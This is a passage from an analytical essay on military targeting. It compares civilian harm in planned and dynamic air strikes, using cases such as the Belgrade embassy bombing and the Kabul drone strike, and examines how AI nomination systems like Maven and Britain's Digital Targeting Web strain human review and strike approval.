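He expects AI to make dynamic targeting far easier, but thinks a war with Russia or China would force divisions to go back to planning, because there would be more targets and too few munitions. Kosovo offers some precedent for the shortage. American forces used nearly 8,500 guided weapons there in 78 days, and Smith notes that another month at that rate might have emptied the stocks. But scarcity mainly encourages staff to ask which targets are worth a missile rather than to check that the target folders are correct.

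### What would be new

Before AI, the main limit on dynamic targeting was the number of people available. According to Odom, a division can usually assemble only one team of analysts to cover all 24 hours, and its field artillery intelligence officer can process only a limited number of targets an hour. The raids in Iraq were similarly limited. Beckett repeats General Stanley McChrystal's story of a four-foot pile of intelligence that sat unexamined in a Baghdad supply closet. Software that could read the pile and propose targets would remove much of this limit. The officers who approve strikes would then become the next limit, and commanders had already shown in the war against Islamic State that they would delegate approval when it caused delays.

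Software could also change why staffs hurry. In earlier campaigns, they skipped steps because a launcher was about to drive away or troops needed help in a town. With software nominating targets, they could hurry to keep up with the queue of proposals, including proposals to strike buildings that would still be there next week. Staffs could instead use the same software to refill the planned target lists that kept running out.

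Beckett wants machines to speed up deliberate targeting, with people still deciding on lethal strikes. But he also suggests that automatic recognition could "potentially even abolish" the vetting process that had slowed the campaign. He suggests, too, that joint doctrine should adopt Planned Dynamic as a third type of targeting once it has proved viable. He repeated both suggestions in Hayworth's 2023 collection. Planned Dynamic began as a workaround for too few analysts and too many reviewers, and he would keep it even if software solved the shortage of analysts.

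## Does the slower route protect civilians better?

Evidence from several wars suggests that the steps Beckett proposed cutting from the deliberate route help protect civilians, because far more civilians have died in unplanned strikes than in planned ones. But unplanned strikes tend to happen in worse circumstances, and the main studies can't show how much of the difference comes from the missing checks.

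### Deaths in planned and unplanned strikes

Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) reports that bombing in Afghanistan killed 116 civilians in 13 incidents in 2006, 321 in 22 incidents in 2007, and 119 in 12 incidents in the first seven months of 2008. Researchers compiled a database of every reported air strike from November 2005 to July 2008, did fieldwork, and interviewed American, NATO and Afghan officials. They took casualty figures from the United Nations, the Afghan human rights commission, a security office for aid organisations, hospitals and the press. NATO and US Central Command disputed the totals, according to AIN's *Report Scores Civilian Deaths, Shortcomings in U.S./NATO Afghan Air Ops* (2008).

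Human Rights Watch divided strikes into those planned against a predetermined target and those called in at short notice, usually to help troops who had run into insurgents. It found only two planned strikes that seemed to have killed civilians, and had doubts about both. One killed four people in a house in December 2006, but may not have been planned. The other killed seven people at a religious school in June 2007, but may have been a rocket attack rather than an air strike. Even if both were planned air strikes, they account for 11 deaths, compared with 556 for all the bombings.

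These figures count only strikes that killed civilians, so they don't show how risky the average strike was. If planned strikes were rare, few would appear on the list even if each was as dangerous as an unplanned one. Suppose that 15 percent of strikes in Afghanistan were planned, as in the later war against Islamic State. If the two routes were equally risky, about seven of the 47 deadly bombings would have been planned. At most two were, so planning would still look safer. If only 4 percent of strikes were planned, that advantage would disappear.

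Human Rights Watch gives a plausible reason for the gap. Before a planned strike, staff made a formal estimate of the risk to civilians and watched the site for hours or days to see who came and went. When troops were under fire, one of the few checks was a quick assessment by the controller on the ground, who might be under fire too. A senior American military lawyer told the researchers that the US would never bomb a compound knowing that civilians were inside, and that "problems happen when we don't know."

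Iraq in 2003 was similar, with an important exception. Human Rights Watch's *Accounts From 'Off Target'* (2003) draws on five weeks of visits to dozens of battlefields and bomb sites in April and May of that year, and on more than 200 interviews. For targets chosen before the war, American staff had estimated the harm to civilians months ahead. A Central Command official said the list had started with over 11,000 aimpoints, and that officers had dropped many and changed the plan for many others to reduce the harm. Human Rights Watch concluded that this had mostly worked.

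The worst results came from 50 hastily arranged strikes on Iraqi leaders. None killed its target, and the four that the researchers could document killed 42 civilians. American intelligence often located the leaders by their satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres, so the caller could have been anywhere in about three hectares of a crowded neighbourhood. A Defense Department source said that staff had not properly estimated the civilian harm for all of these strikes because they thought they had no time.

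Strikes on Iraqi troops in the field were the exception. The troops were also "emerging" targets, which staff had not planned for before the war, but the researchers found no civilian casualties from these strikes except where aircraft had dropped cluster bombs.

Evidence from the war against Islamic State is less favourable to the deliberate route. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) analysed 1,311 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, which The New York Times had obtained through records requests and lawsuits. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. The newspaper visited the sites of 60 incidents the military had judged credible and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed.

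Misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents at the sites and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. It was as frequent in strikes planned far in advance as in those made on fresh intelligence of a threat. In January 2017, for example, the military expected no civilian casualties from a planned attack on a "foreign fighter headquarters" in Mosul, but the target was actually three family homes, where the strike killed 16 people.

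Khan does not give separate death counts for planned and dynamic strikes. The newspaper also went mostly to places where civilians had reportedly died, so its sample cannot be used to estimate how many planned strikes harmed nobody. Planned strikes could have gone wrong less often overall, even if misidentification was just as common among those that did. But the sample is evidence against the idea that a long review reliably establishes what a building is.

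Official statistics may understate how often strikes kill civilians because of misidentification. On his page at CNA, the research organisation where he worked, former Pentagon and State Department adviser Larry Lewis says strikes kill civilians in two main ways. Either the target is valid and civilians happen to be nearby, or the force is wrong about the target. The military's files blamed misidentification in only 4 percent of cases. In a footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Lewis and a colleague argued that the military would tend to undercount misidentifications when it had few troops on the ground to find out who had died.

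Lewis had tried to find patterns across the casualty files for the same study, but told Khan that almost all of his findings had been cut. According to The Cipher Brief, the published part concluded that delegating the authority to approve strikes was not a major factor in the rise in civilian casualties. If so, moving approval down to colonels did less damage than one might fear. But Lewis said that the study relied mainly on interviews with the officers who assess casualties, and that they could identify some immediate causes but few of the systematic ones.

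The battle for Raqqa in 2017 offers little basis for comparison because so few strikes there were planned. RAND found that the vast majority of air strikes were dynamic, often requested by fighters on the ground. Its study drew on strike logs, casualty assessments and interviews with more than 80 people, according to a summary, *Civilian Casualties*. The battle caused as many as 1,600 civilian casualties, according to CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*. RAND also blamed choices that commanders made well before any particular strike. The Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn't do enough to lessen civilian casualties* reported that these included surrounding the city and relying on air power to put fewer American troops at risk.

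### The checks or the circumstances?

A patrol that has walked into an ambush can't wait three days for a pattern-of-life study. Human Rights Watch itself called the higher death toll in such cases unsurprising, since these fights often start because the troops had poor intelligence about the area. That poor intelligence then affects the air strike too. Some of the excess deaths might have occurred even if the staff had completed every form.

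The risk to civilians also depends on the enemy's behaviour. In the Arghandab district in 2007, Taliban fighters occupied a village, stopped the residents from leaving and prepared firing positions in their homes. When a small American force arrived, the fighters attacked it from the houses, and American air strikes and tank fire killed four civilians. Planners can often avoid a village like that or choose another day, whereas the soldiers had to fight where they were.

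Researchers should not subtract all of this as a distortion, though. Planned strikes are safer partly because planners reject dangerous targets, as they did with many of the aimpoints in Iraq. A study that compared only the strikes that went ahead would miss the people who lived because a planner had removed their neighbourhood from the list.

The leadership strikes in Iraq help a little to separate the effects of haste from those of combat. No American troops were under fire at the houses where staff thought Saddam Hussein might be, so danger to troops cannot explain the 42 deaths. But the low toll from strikes on the Iraqi army suggests that haste does less harm when the target is easy to recognise and away from homes. Better checks might have stopped the leadership strikes, but more time would not have located a satellite phone more precisely.

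Another partial test came in July 2007, when the US and NATO changed their tactics in Afghanistan. They promised to use smaller bombs and delay attacks where civilians might be at risk. Civilian deaths from air strikes fell to 49 in the last five months of the year, even though the total weight of bombs increased. But the fighting also moved to thinly populated mountains, which may explain part of the drop, and deaths rose again in 2008.

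None of these studies separates the effect of the route from that of the situation. To do that, researchers would need a record of all strikes in an area, including those that harmed no civilians, and would have to compare planned and unplanned attacks in which the targets, the number of civilians nearby and the danger to friendly troops were similar. Khan and a sociologist had earlier done part of this work. They investigated 103 air strikes in a sample area of northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Sorting such a sample into planned and unplanned strikes would be a good start.

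Even without that study, the checks seem likely to save lives. At the sites the Times visited, failure to notice civilians was a factor in incidents that caused nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries. Analysts sometimes scanned an area for as little as 11 seconds before deciding it was empty. Watching for longer would surely have revealed some civilians, though how many is unknown. It would have missed others, because families often stayed indoors for days during the fighting.

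### The embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The attack was planned, and the target had been under review for weeks.

The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which helped equip the Yugoslav military. CIA officers began considering it in March. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates, and none of the three maps they consulted marked the building.

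*Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), the American explanation to the Chinese government, describes how an intelligence officer in Washington tried to locate the target headquarters on Bulevar Umetnosti using a method that soldiers learn for finding distant objects. The officer knew the addresses of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile east of the street, and found them on the map. The officer then drew parallel lines from these landmarks to Bulevar Umetnosti, wrongly assuming that the house numbers ran the same way in both places. The method led to the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the target.

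Several groups then reviewed the nomination without asking how the location was found. Tenet (1999), then head of the CIA, testified in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* that the agency had considered the target at three meetings, where nobody explained or questioned the method. The package sent to the military included no warning about it. Reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the coordinates were correct and focused on the target's military value, the means of attack and the risk to nearby buildings. By mistake, no agency outside the Defense Department examined the package after European Command submitted it for approval.

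CIA officers also had no written procedure to follow. The agency did not normally assemble its own target packages, and this was the only target it selected in the campaign, according to Time.

The no-strike check should still have caught the error. Staff looked up the coordinates in several databases, but all of them listed the Chinese embassy at its old address, about four miles away, which it had left in 1996. American diplomats had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book and a 1997 intelligence report, but nobody had copied it into the databases. Updating them was unglamorous work that managers often cut when staff were short, and embassies were a low priority because they weren't intended targets.

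Checking several databases gave little extra protection because the outdated entry had been copied from one to another, including the no-strike list. European Command's check on the coordinates was even weaker, since it could only show whether the target sheet matched what a mapping analyst had entered in the database. Satellite pictures didn't help either, as they showed an office building with no visible flag.

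One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the headquarters. The officer was not working on the target but learned of it by chance, and remembered that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May the officer phoned a colleague at the task force in Naples. That evening the officer found information that supported the suspicion, but left for a training course without passing it on. Back at work on the afternoon of 7 May, the officer found out that the building was on that night's list and rang Naples again, but the bomber was already on its way. The people in Naples later said they had understood the caller to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate.

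The bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs, and all of them hit the building the crew had aimed at. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff.

This kind of mistake seemed to be very rare, which counts in favour of the deliberate route. Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, told Congress as deputy secretary of defense that NATO had attacked over 900 targets and caused unintended damage on 30 occasions. The embassy bombing was the only one of these in which analysts had misidentified the building while developing the target. But investigators had not yet found the cause of 14 of the incidents. The embassy error might also never have come to light if the officer's lines had led to an ordinary office block instead of an embassy.

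### The car in Kabul

In August 2021, an American drone struck a car in Kabul. Officials said they had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives, but the Times found that the strike had killed ten members of an Afghan family. Seven of them were children, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. The Washington Examiner reported that the man the operators had targeted, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. A spokesman for Central Command later cited the case as an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

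Khan's account of a similar strike in Mosul, in February 2017, shows how this can happen within minutes. American forces had heard of a dark, heavily armoured car bomb. A coordinator searching a video feed noticed a green car whose windows seemed to be covered. It had no visible armour, but the coordinator identified it and a white car behind it as car bombs. Both cars were driving away from the front line. They stopped at a junction where several people were standing, and the officer in charge approved the strike.

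The car was a blue Opel carrying a couple and their two children. They were fleeing the fighting with relatives, who were in the white car. The strike killed the family and three other people. The bystanders were visible in the video, but nobody mentioned them in the messages before the attack.

At the hearing on the embassy, Representative Julian Dixon said that a pilot's split-second mistake under fire deserves compassion, but an error made over weeks of planning "demands that we do better". The strikes in Kabul and Mosul don't fit either description. The people following the cars were watching them on a screen, and in Mosul they had already seen evidence against their theory. A separate reviewer might have asked why a car judged to be heavily armoured had no armour.

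### Thin and outdated knowledge

Dynamic strikes tend to fail because the staff know too little about the target. They can see it now, but they may not know who lives there or what happened before the camera began watching. Deliberate strikes are more likely to fail because the staff's information is out of date. The file may be detailed and well documented, but people move and buildings change hands without anyone updating it.

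The June 2015 attack on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, was a case of deliberate targeting. Planners changed their choice of bombs until their model predicted no civilian deaths, and they thought the nearest building of concern was a shed. But displaced families had recently moved into abandoned houses in the area. The factory's explosives also set off a second blast far larger than the planners had allowed for. As many as 70 people died, according to the military's investigation.

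Few cases are purely one or the other. In Belgrade, the check failed because the databases were outdated, but the original error was a bad guess that reviewers mistook for an established fact. In the Nijrab district of Afghanistan in 2007, an unplanned strike on two suspected fighters killed nine civilians in a house. A relative of the family said American troops had searched the house the day before. If so, the soldiers had seen women and children there, and that information either didn't reach the people who ordered the strike or didn't change their minds.

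The distinction between thin and outdated knowledge still matters because the remedies differ. More time helps with thin knowledge if staff spend it watching the target or asking people who know the area. With outdated knowledge, every extra day between the research and the strike makes the problem worse unless somebody checks again. That check needs a fresh source, since the reviewers in the Belgrade case had repeatedly checked copies of the same mistake. The age of the information is also at issue in the 2026 strike at Minab, in Iran.

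A strike can combine old intelligence with a rushed check for civilians. In March 2017, American forces attacked two Islamic State headquarters and two other targets in Tabqa, Syria, killing at least ten civilians. Officers had identified the targets earlier but waited to strike until allied troops were advancing into the town. The military's review found that the case for each headquarters rested on a single report from months before. Analysts had only one minute of video of one building, and less than two minutes of the other, to check for civilians. A staff that takes targets from old files and approves them in minutes would run the same risk.

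## How does machine-speed nomination change the deliberate process?

Software speeds up some steps of deliberate targeting far more than others. It can search pictures, gather intelligence and fill in forms within minutes, but somebody still has to find out whether a building is a workshop or a home. When nominations arrive faster than a staff can check them, the commander has to find more reviewers, let targets wait or accept shorter reviews.

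### From a picture to a strike order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the most detailed public description of the system. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

The system first collects data such as drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Object-recognition programs draw a yellow box around each potential target in the pictures. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

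Suppose one of the boxes is around the missile launcher from the earlier example. A user selects the box, and the system proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit the launcher. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the software then sends the strike request up the chain of command. After approval, the user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

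Language models, which are programs that work with text, can now produce whole lists of targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can ask for all the targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system can use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

In the demonstrations CSIS describes, the user goes from a detected object to a choice of weapons with no obvious break between nominating the object for study and nominating it for attack. A short demonstration may leave steps out, and Palantir lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among the system's functions, so a staff could presumably build target folders, vetting and validation into the sequence. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) note in *Beyond Targeting* that users of such systems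 can redesign the sequence, for example by running steps in parallel. The number of checks a target passes may therefore depend on how a headquarters has set up its software.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says that before Maven, staff used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. This was slow and caused mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that one headquarters has moved to the no-strike list while another is still working from an old spreadsheet. A single shared record should prevent that, but it may also mean that fewer people handle each target and have a chance to notice an error. On the other hand, the officer who doubted the Belgrade target might have attached a warning to a shared record instead of telephoning Naples.

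### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is building a similar system, the Digital Targeting Web. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a series of connected systems with three elements: sensors, "deciders" and "effectors" (weapons or other means of acting). In one of POST's examples, a radar detects a suspected tank and the system alerts a commander to a nearby drone. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon in the area.

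The government promised to deliver the first elements of the web in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. It announced £1 billion for the work in 2025, and Janes reports that it added £1.8 billion in June 2026.

In *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the UK Ministry of Defence asks companies for software that automatically identifies targets and presents them to users. One of the book's guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". The ministry also wants people to stay "in the loop" and validate what the AI proposes. The book lists problems for industry to solve, so it shows what the ministry intends rather than what it already has.

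Ministry officials were blunter in slides they prepared for companies the same month. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) quote one of the principles in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*: "automation by default, human by exception". They found that practitioners often had no common understanding of how their jobs would change.

The principle is fairly harmless if it covers only moving data between systems. If it covers identifying targets, software would handle the ordinary cases and pass the unusual ones to a person. That has the same weakness as optional vetting, because a person or program must first recognise that a case is unusual. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes nearly the opposite rule, in which doctrine fixes the points at which a person must decide.

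According to another of the slides, "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards are extra steps and inherently take time. They are right on this point, because an automatic check can replace a slower manual one but still takes longer than no check.

### How much faster, and who says so

The best-known figure comes from exercises in which, Probasco reports, about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps, an American army headquarters that helped develop Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had the support of more than 2,000. The comparison may overstate the software's benefit. The cell that Smith describes at the air headquarters had only 25 people, so most of the 2,000 were probably support staff elsewhere. Retired Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's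 work on Maven, made a more modest claim, that the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower. His claim was reported by Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Economist.

CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 Iran campaign, ten times what it says was possible before. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from object recognition. One of the corps's generals said a "target pass" now takes less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET, though this seems to mean passing a target along rather than examining it.

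Commanders want to go further. Probasco found that army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, Hart (2025) recalls that NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011, and calls for capacity to grow more than tenfold without adding staff. Hart is a retired British air vice-marshal who now advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing.

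Many of these people commissioned, use or sell the technology, and none of the figures measures how often the staff identified a target correctly. CSIS nevertheless concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", partly because users can check AI's object labels. A button for rejecting a label is useful, but it doesn't show that users have the time or evidence to use it well.

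### The three-day cycle

Fast nomination doesn't by itself produce a fast tasking order. In the 72-hour version of the air tasking cycle that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, developing and nominating targets takes about 24 hours, matching them to weapons and aircraft takes 30, with some overlap, and writing the order takes six. Much of this is clerical work on spreadsheets and slides.

They think software could cut the time needed to schedule aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few hours, and the time needed to write the order to however long people take to check it. Choosing the weapons and planning each mission would still require experienced staff. They know of no system that yet manages the whole air cycle this way.

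At present the target list closes 36 hours before the order takes effect, and only a few aircraft are on standby for dynamic targets. A commander who wants to hit dozens of known targets within a day or two has too many for dynamic targeting and is too late to put them in the order. One of the two writers saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Software that keeps proposing and re-ranking targets will create more of these cases.

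A shorter cycle could bring such targets back into the deliberate route. That would be good for civilians if the hours saved came from scheduling, but bad if they came from review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly note that a staff planning ammunition deliveries can use the time it saves either to react sooner or to examine the plan for longer. They also warn that leaders who see how quickly software moves information may underestimate how many people and how much time judgement requires.

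### The arithmetic of review

If 20 reviewers are always on duty and have to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, they have 480 hours, or 28,800 minutes, to divide among the targets. That gives each target 28.8 minutes of one person's time. These are round numbers for illustration, based on the size of the corps's cell and the first day in Iran. If an analyst, a lawyer and a weapons specialist each have to look at every target, they get an average of less than ten minutes each.

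If a proper review instead takes two hours, the reviews require 2,000 hours of work a day, or about 83 reviewers on duty at any moment. With eight-hour shifts, that means 250 people, without allowing for days off.

If a commander keeps the 20 reviewers and allows two hours per review, they will complete 240 reviews a day while the queue grows by 760 a day. After a week, 5,320 targets will be waiting, and a new one will wait about 22 days. By then the launcher will have gone and the workshop may have closed. The alternative is to shorten the reviews. At the 1,000 decisions an hour the army hopes for, each person in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision.

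A force can reduce this review workload in several ways. It needs to review only the targets it has the weapons to strike, so staff can discard low-priority nominations unread. A tank in an open field doesn't need two hours of review. Staff can also review many targets before a war begins, so 1,000 strikes in a day don't require 1,000 reviews that day. The problem is worst once the prepared list has run out, as it did within days in 2003, and new nominations have to keep pace with the strikes.

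Software also makes each hour of review more productive. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that were literally true, a two-hour review included less than four minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, a 28.8-minute review would include eight times as much.

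This is the best argument that reviews can be faster without being worse. But Cukor's percentages are surely rough, and collecting data can also help an analyst judge its reliability. An analyst who pulls three reports from three places may notice that two disagree, or that all three copied the same source.

### How old is the file?

Reviewing targets in advance and storing them in a target bank leaves less review to do during a campaign, but the files go out of date. Suppose 1 percent of sites change use each year (an invented rate). After ten years, about 9.6 percent of the entries would be wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰). In a bank of 13,000 targets, roughly the number Klare says American forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, about 1,240 entries would be wrong.

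The real rate is unknown and must vary widely between targets. A missile silo is unlikely to change use, but a rented house may have new tenants every year. In a war, displaced families can also move into empty buildings, as they did in Hawija.

Rechecking all 13,000 entries every 90 days means about 144 checks a day. At two hours each, that would occupy 12 reviewers around the clock, compared with the 83 needed to review 1,000 targets in one day. On average, an entry would have been last checked 45 days earlier, and at the same invented rate about 16 entries would be wrong at any time, provided every recheck caught every change. So a force that expects to strike quickly can do much of the checking beforehand with a small staff, if it is willing to pay reviewers in years when nothing happens.

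Each check needs new information, though, and even a recent satellite picture may show that a building is still standing but not who is inside. Tollast and colleagues write that Israel uses AI-enabled databases to track and update thousands of stored targets.

Fast software makes neglected files more dangerous. When an officer asks for every missile site in a province, the program can retrieve a ten-year-old entry as quickly as one from last week. Unless the screen shows the date of the evidence, the two may look equally reliable. In the Minab case, discussed below, some of the data seem to have been about a decade old, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026).

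### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's answer more than the evidence justifies. A reviewer may accept a wrong label, or may overlook a clinic because the software didn't flag it. Experiments published in 2026 had mixed results on how serious this bias is.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court cases with an AI assistant. They caught most of its errors but accepted some, and on most of the legal requirements they did better than the assistant alone or reviewers without it. This is encouraging, but a court file contains much of the evidence a reviewer needs, and a target folder may not.

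*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a bigger problem with hard questions. The AI got 76 of 122 wrong. When participants saw its two best answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right but no better on the rest, where they adopted wrong answers more often than not. Giving people smaller parts of the question, without the AI's answer, avoided this pattern but hardly improved their accuracy.

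The experiment closest to targeting is more reassuring, because it found that military cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target in an invented scenario. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

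But the cadets were filling in a survey that typically took 12 minutes, not working through the night on a queue of targets. They also decided for themselves before seeing the advice, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box first. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people make more of these errors when the software is consistently accurate. Better software could therefore make reviewers less watchful and its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

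People can also trust software too little. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts assessed half the images under time pressure. They did better overall with the AI, but in about 7 percent of cases they abandoned a correct first estimate after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but it did make them larger. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether people rely more on automation when rushed.

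Even if reviewers stay equally alert, more nominations mean more mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch three-quarters of those (these rates are also invented). With 100 nominations a day, one bad target gets through every two days, while with 1,000, five get through every day. A force that strikes ten times as many targets has to cut its error rate by nine-tenths to keep the number of mistaken strikes constant.

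### Who approves the strikes?

An officer also has to approve each strike. At five minutes each, 1,000 approvals a day would take 83 hours, so four officers would have to be available at all times. Generals have other duties, so the obvious solution is to let more junior people approve strikes.

Tollast and colleagues argue that in any large war, with hundreds of strikes a day, authority over most strikes, especially those on targets of opportunity, will have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. British ministers and senior officials are used to following sensitive operations closely, which was mostly manageable when planning took weeks. Pictures of the damage now appear on social media immediately, so ministers may want tighter control just as the number of strikes makes it impractical.

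Hart also wants authority held at the lowest appropriate level, partly because an enemy such as Russia could cut the links between headquarters and units. For some urgent targets, such as artillery, he would let the system direct an attack without direct human involvement.

Delegating target decisions because the queue of nominations is long is different from delegating them because a unit has lost communications. The commander of a unit that is cut off may be the only person who can decide, but when the problem is a long queue, a senior officer could still decide if the staff put fewer nominations forward.

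Delegation isn't necessarily dangerous. The study Lewis worked on had limits, but it did not find delegation to be a major factor in civilian casualties. A captain near the front may know the area better than a general. Rank probably matters less than whether the officer has a lawyer, an analyst and enough time to ask for another look. But a junior officer might find it harder to delay a strike that the software has ranked first and a superior wants done by evening.

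### Three possible outcomes

All targeting might become dynamic, with staffs assigning each target to the next available weapon instead of putting it into orders days ahead. The Digital Targeting Web tends in this direction, since Tollast and colleagues describe multiplying dynamic strikes as one of its aims. This makes sense for tanks and launchers because they move, but if the target is a building that will still be there next week, staffs would give up time they could have spent checking.

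Alternatively, targets could still be labeled deliberate and go through all the paperwork, but without real deliberation. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, raised a similar concern in remarks Klare quotes, warning that approval could become "a mere formality" if people just rely on the machine's output.

In the third outcome, machines let more targets receive full checks. Software would do the collecting and scheduling, and reviewers would use the time saved to question identifications, look for civilians and recheck old files. The court experiment gives some reason to think people and software can work well together this way.

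All three could happen in the same campaign, for different kinds of target. The best way to tell them apart would be to measure what reviewers do, for example by adding known errors to the queue during exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch.

| Evidence | Everything becomes dynamic | Deliberate in name only | More targets get full checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on buildings outside the planned order | Many, even where there was time to wait | Few | Few |
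| Review time per target | Minutes | Minutes | As long as the target requires |
| Evidence behind the identification | Recent, but often with little history | Often old and not rechecked | Rechecked against a new source |
| Errors planted in exercises | Reviewers miss many | Reviewers miss many | Reviewers catch most |

A system that handles every step on one screen could record much of this automatically, including when a reviewer opened a file and how long it stayed open. But the United States may not even record which of its strikes used AI, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Outsiders usually learn only how many targets a force has struck, and that number could be the same in all three cases.

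## Does a target nominated by software count as planned or unanticipated?

A target nominated by software can be either planned or unanticipated. American and NATO doctrine sort targets by what the force knew and when it arranged the attack, and none of the public definitions depends on whether an analyst or a program made the nomination. These definitions are enough to classify the simple cases, but under them a target that someone looked at for two minutes can get the same label as one that analysts studied for three weeks.

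### How the definitions changed

In 2007 the Joint Chiefs of Staff classified targets of opportunity mainly by what the force knew. A target was unplanned if staff had known it existed, and unanticipated if they hadn't known about it or hadn't expected it.

By 2013 an unplanned target also had to be on a target list. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff narrowed the requirement to the joint target list or the restricted target list, which contain only validated targets.

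The change left a gap for targets that are known but not yet validated. Suppose analysts have worked on a warehouse for a week, but no board has validated it. The warehouse isn't an unplanned target, because it is on neither list. It is also hard to call unanticipated, since the staff know about it and expect it to be there. NATO avoids the problem by explicitly allowing dynamic targeting of "targets in development". If software proposes candidates faster than boards can validate them, many more American targets will fit neither category.

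NATO reserves deliberate targeting for validated targets that the force knows exist and intends to strike at a set time or on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff did not detect, locate or select soon enough for deliberate targeting. Listing these three steps separately helps with mobile targets, because staff may know for months that a target exists without knowing where it is.

A later American edition might include a rule about software, but the public can't open the current text.

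### Software in the 2018 doctrine

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nominations for the prioritised list come from component commanders, national agencies, supporting commands and the joint commander's staff. These are all organisations, so a program's proposal presumably has to be submitted under somebody's name. But an appendix on automation describes the Joint Targeting Toolbox, a set of programs whose functions include nominating targets for attack. In 2018 this probably meant helping an analyst prepare and submit a nomination, though the appendix doesn't specify.

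The same appendix encourages commanders to automate steps where they can, but warns staff not to rely on automation for targeting expertise. It treats fast, automated information as especially important in dynamic targeting, but cautions that automation is poorly suited to data that change or expire quickly. In its example, a system passes weather data to someone who doesn't know the data's weaknesses or whether a forecaster has reviewed them. Dynamic targeting depends heavily on quickly changing data, so the two pieces of advice are hard to follow together. Neither piece of advice affects how staff should label the target.

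### A depot proposed three weeks ahead

Suppose a program proposes a fuel depot three weeks before the intended strike, and a board approves it. The depot is a planned target once the force schedules an attack on it.

How a target is classified can depend on which board approved it. If a validation board has put the depot on the target list, but an aircraft with spare bombs hits it before the commander approves it for an order, the depot is an unplanned target, even though the program proposed it weeks earlier.

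The depot would still count as a planned target if the program had proposed it in the morning and people had approved it in time for an order closing at noon, because the three weeks are not part of the definition.

A NATO validation board would also check more than an American one, because NATO validation covers the accuracy and credibility of the sources behind the target. The board ought therefore to ask what the program based its proposal on.

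### A launcher in an unexpected place

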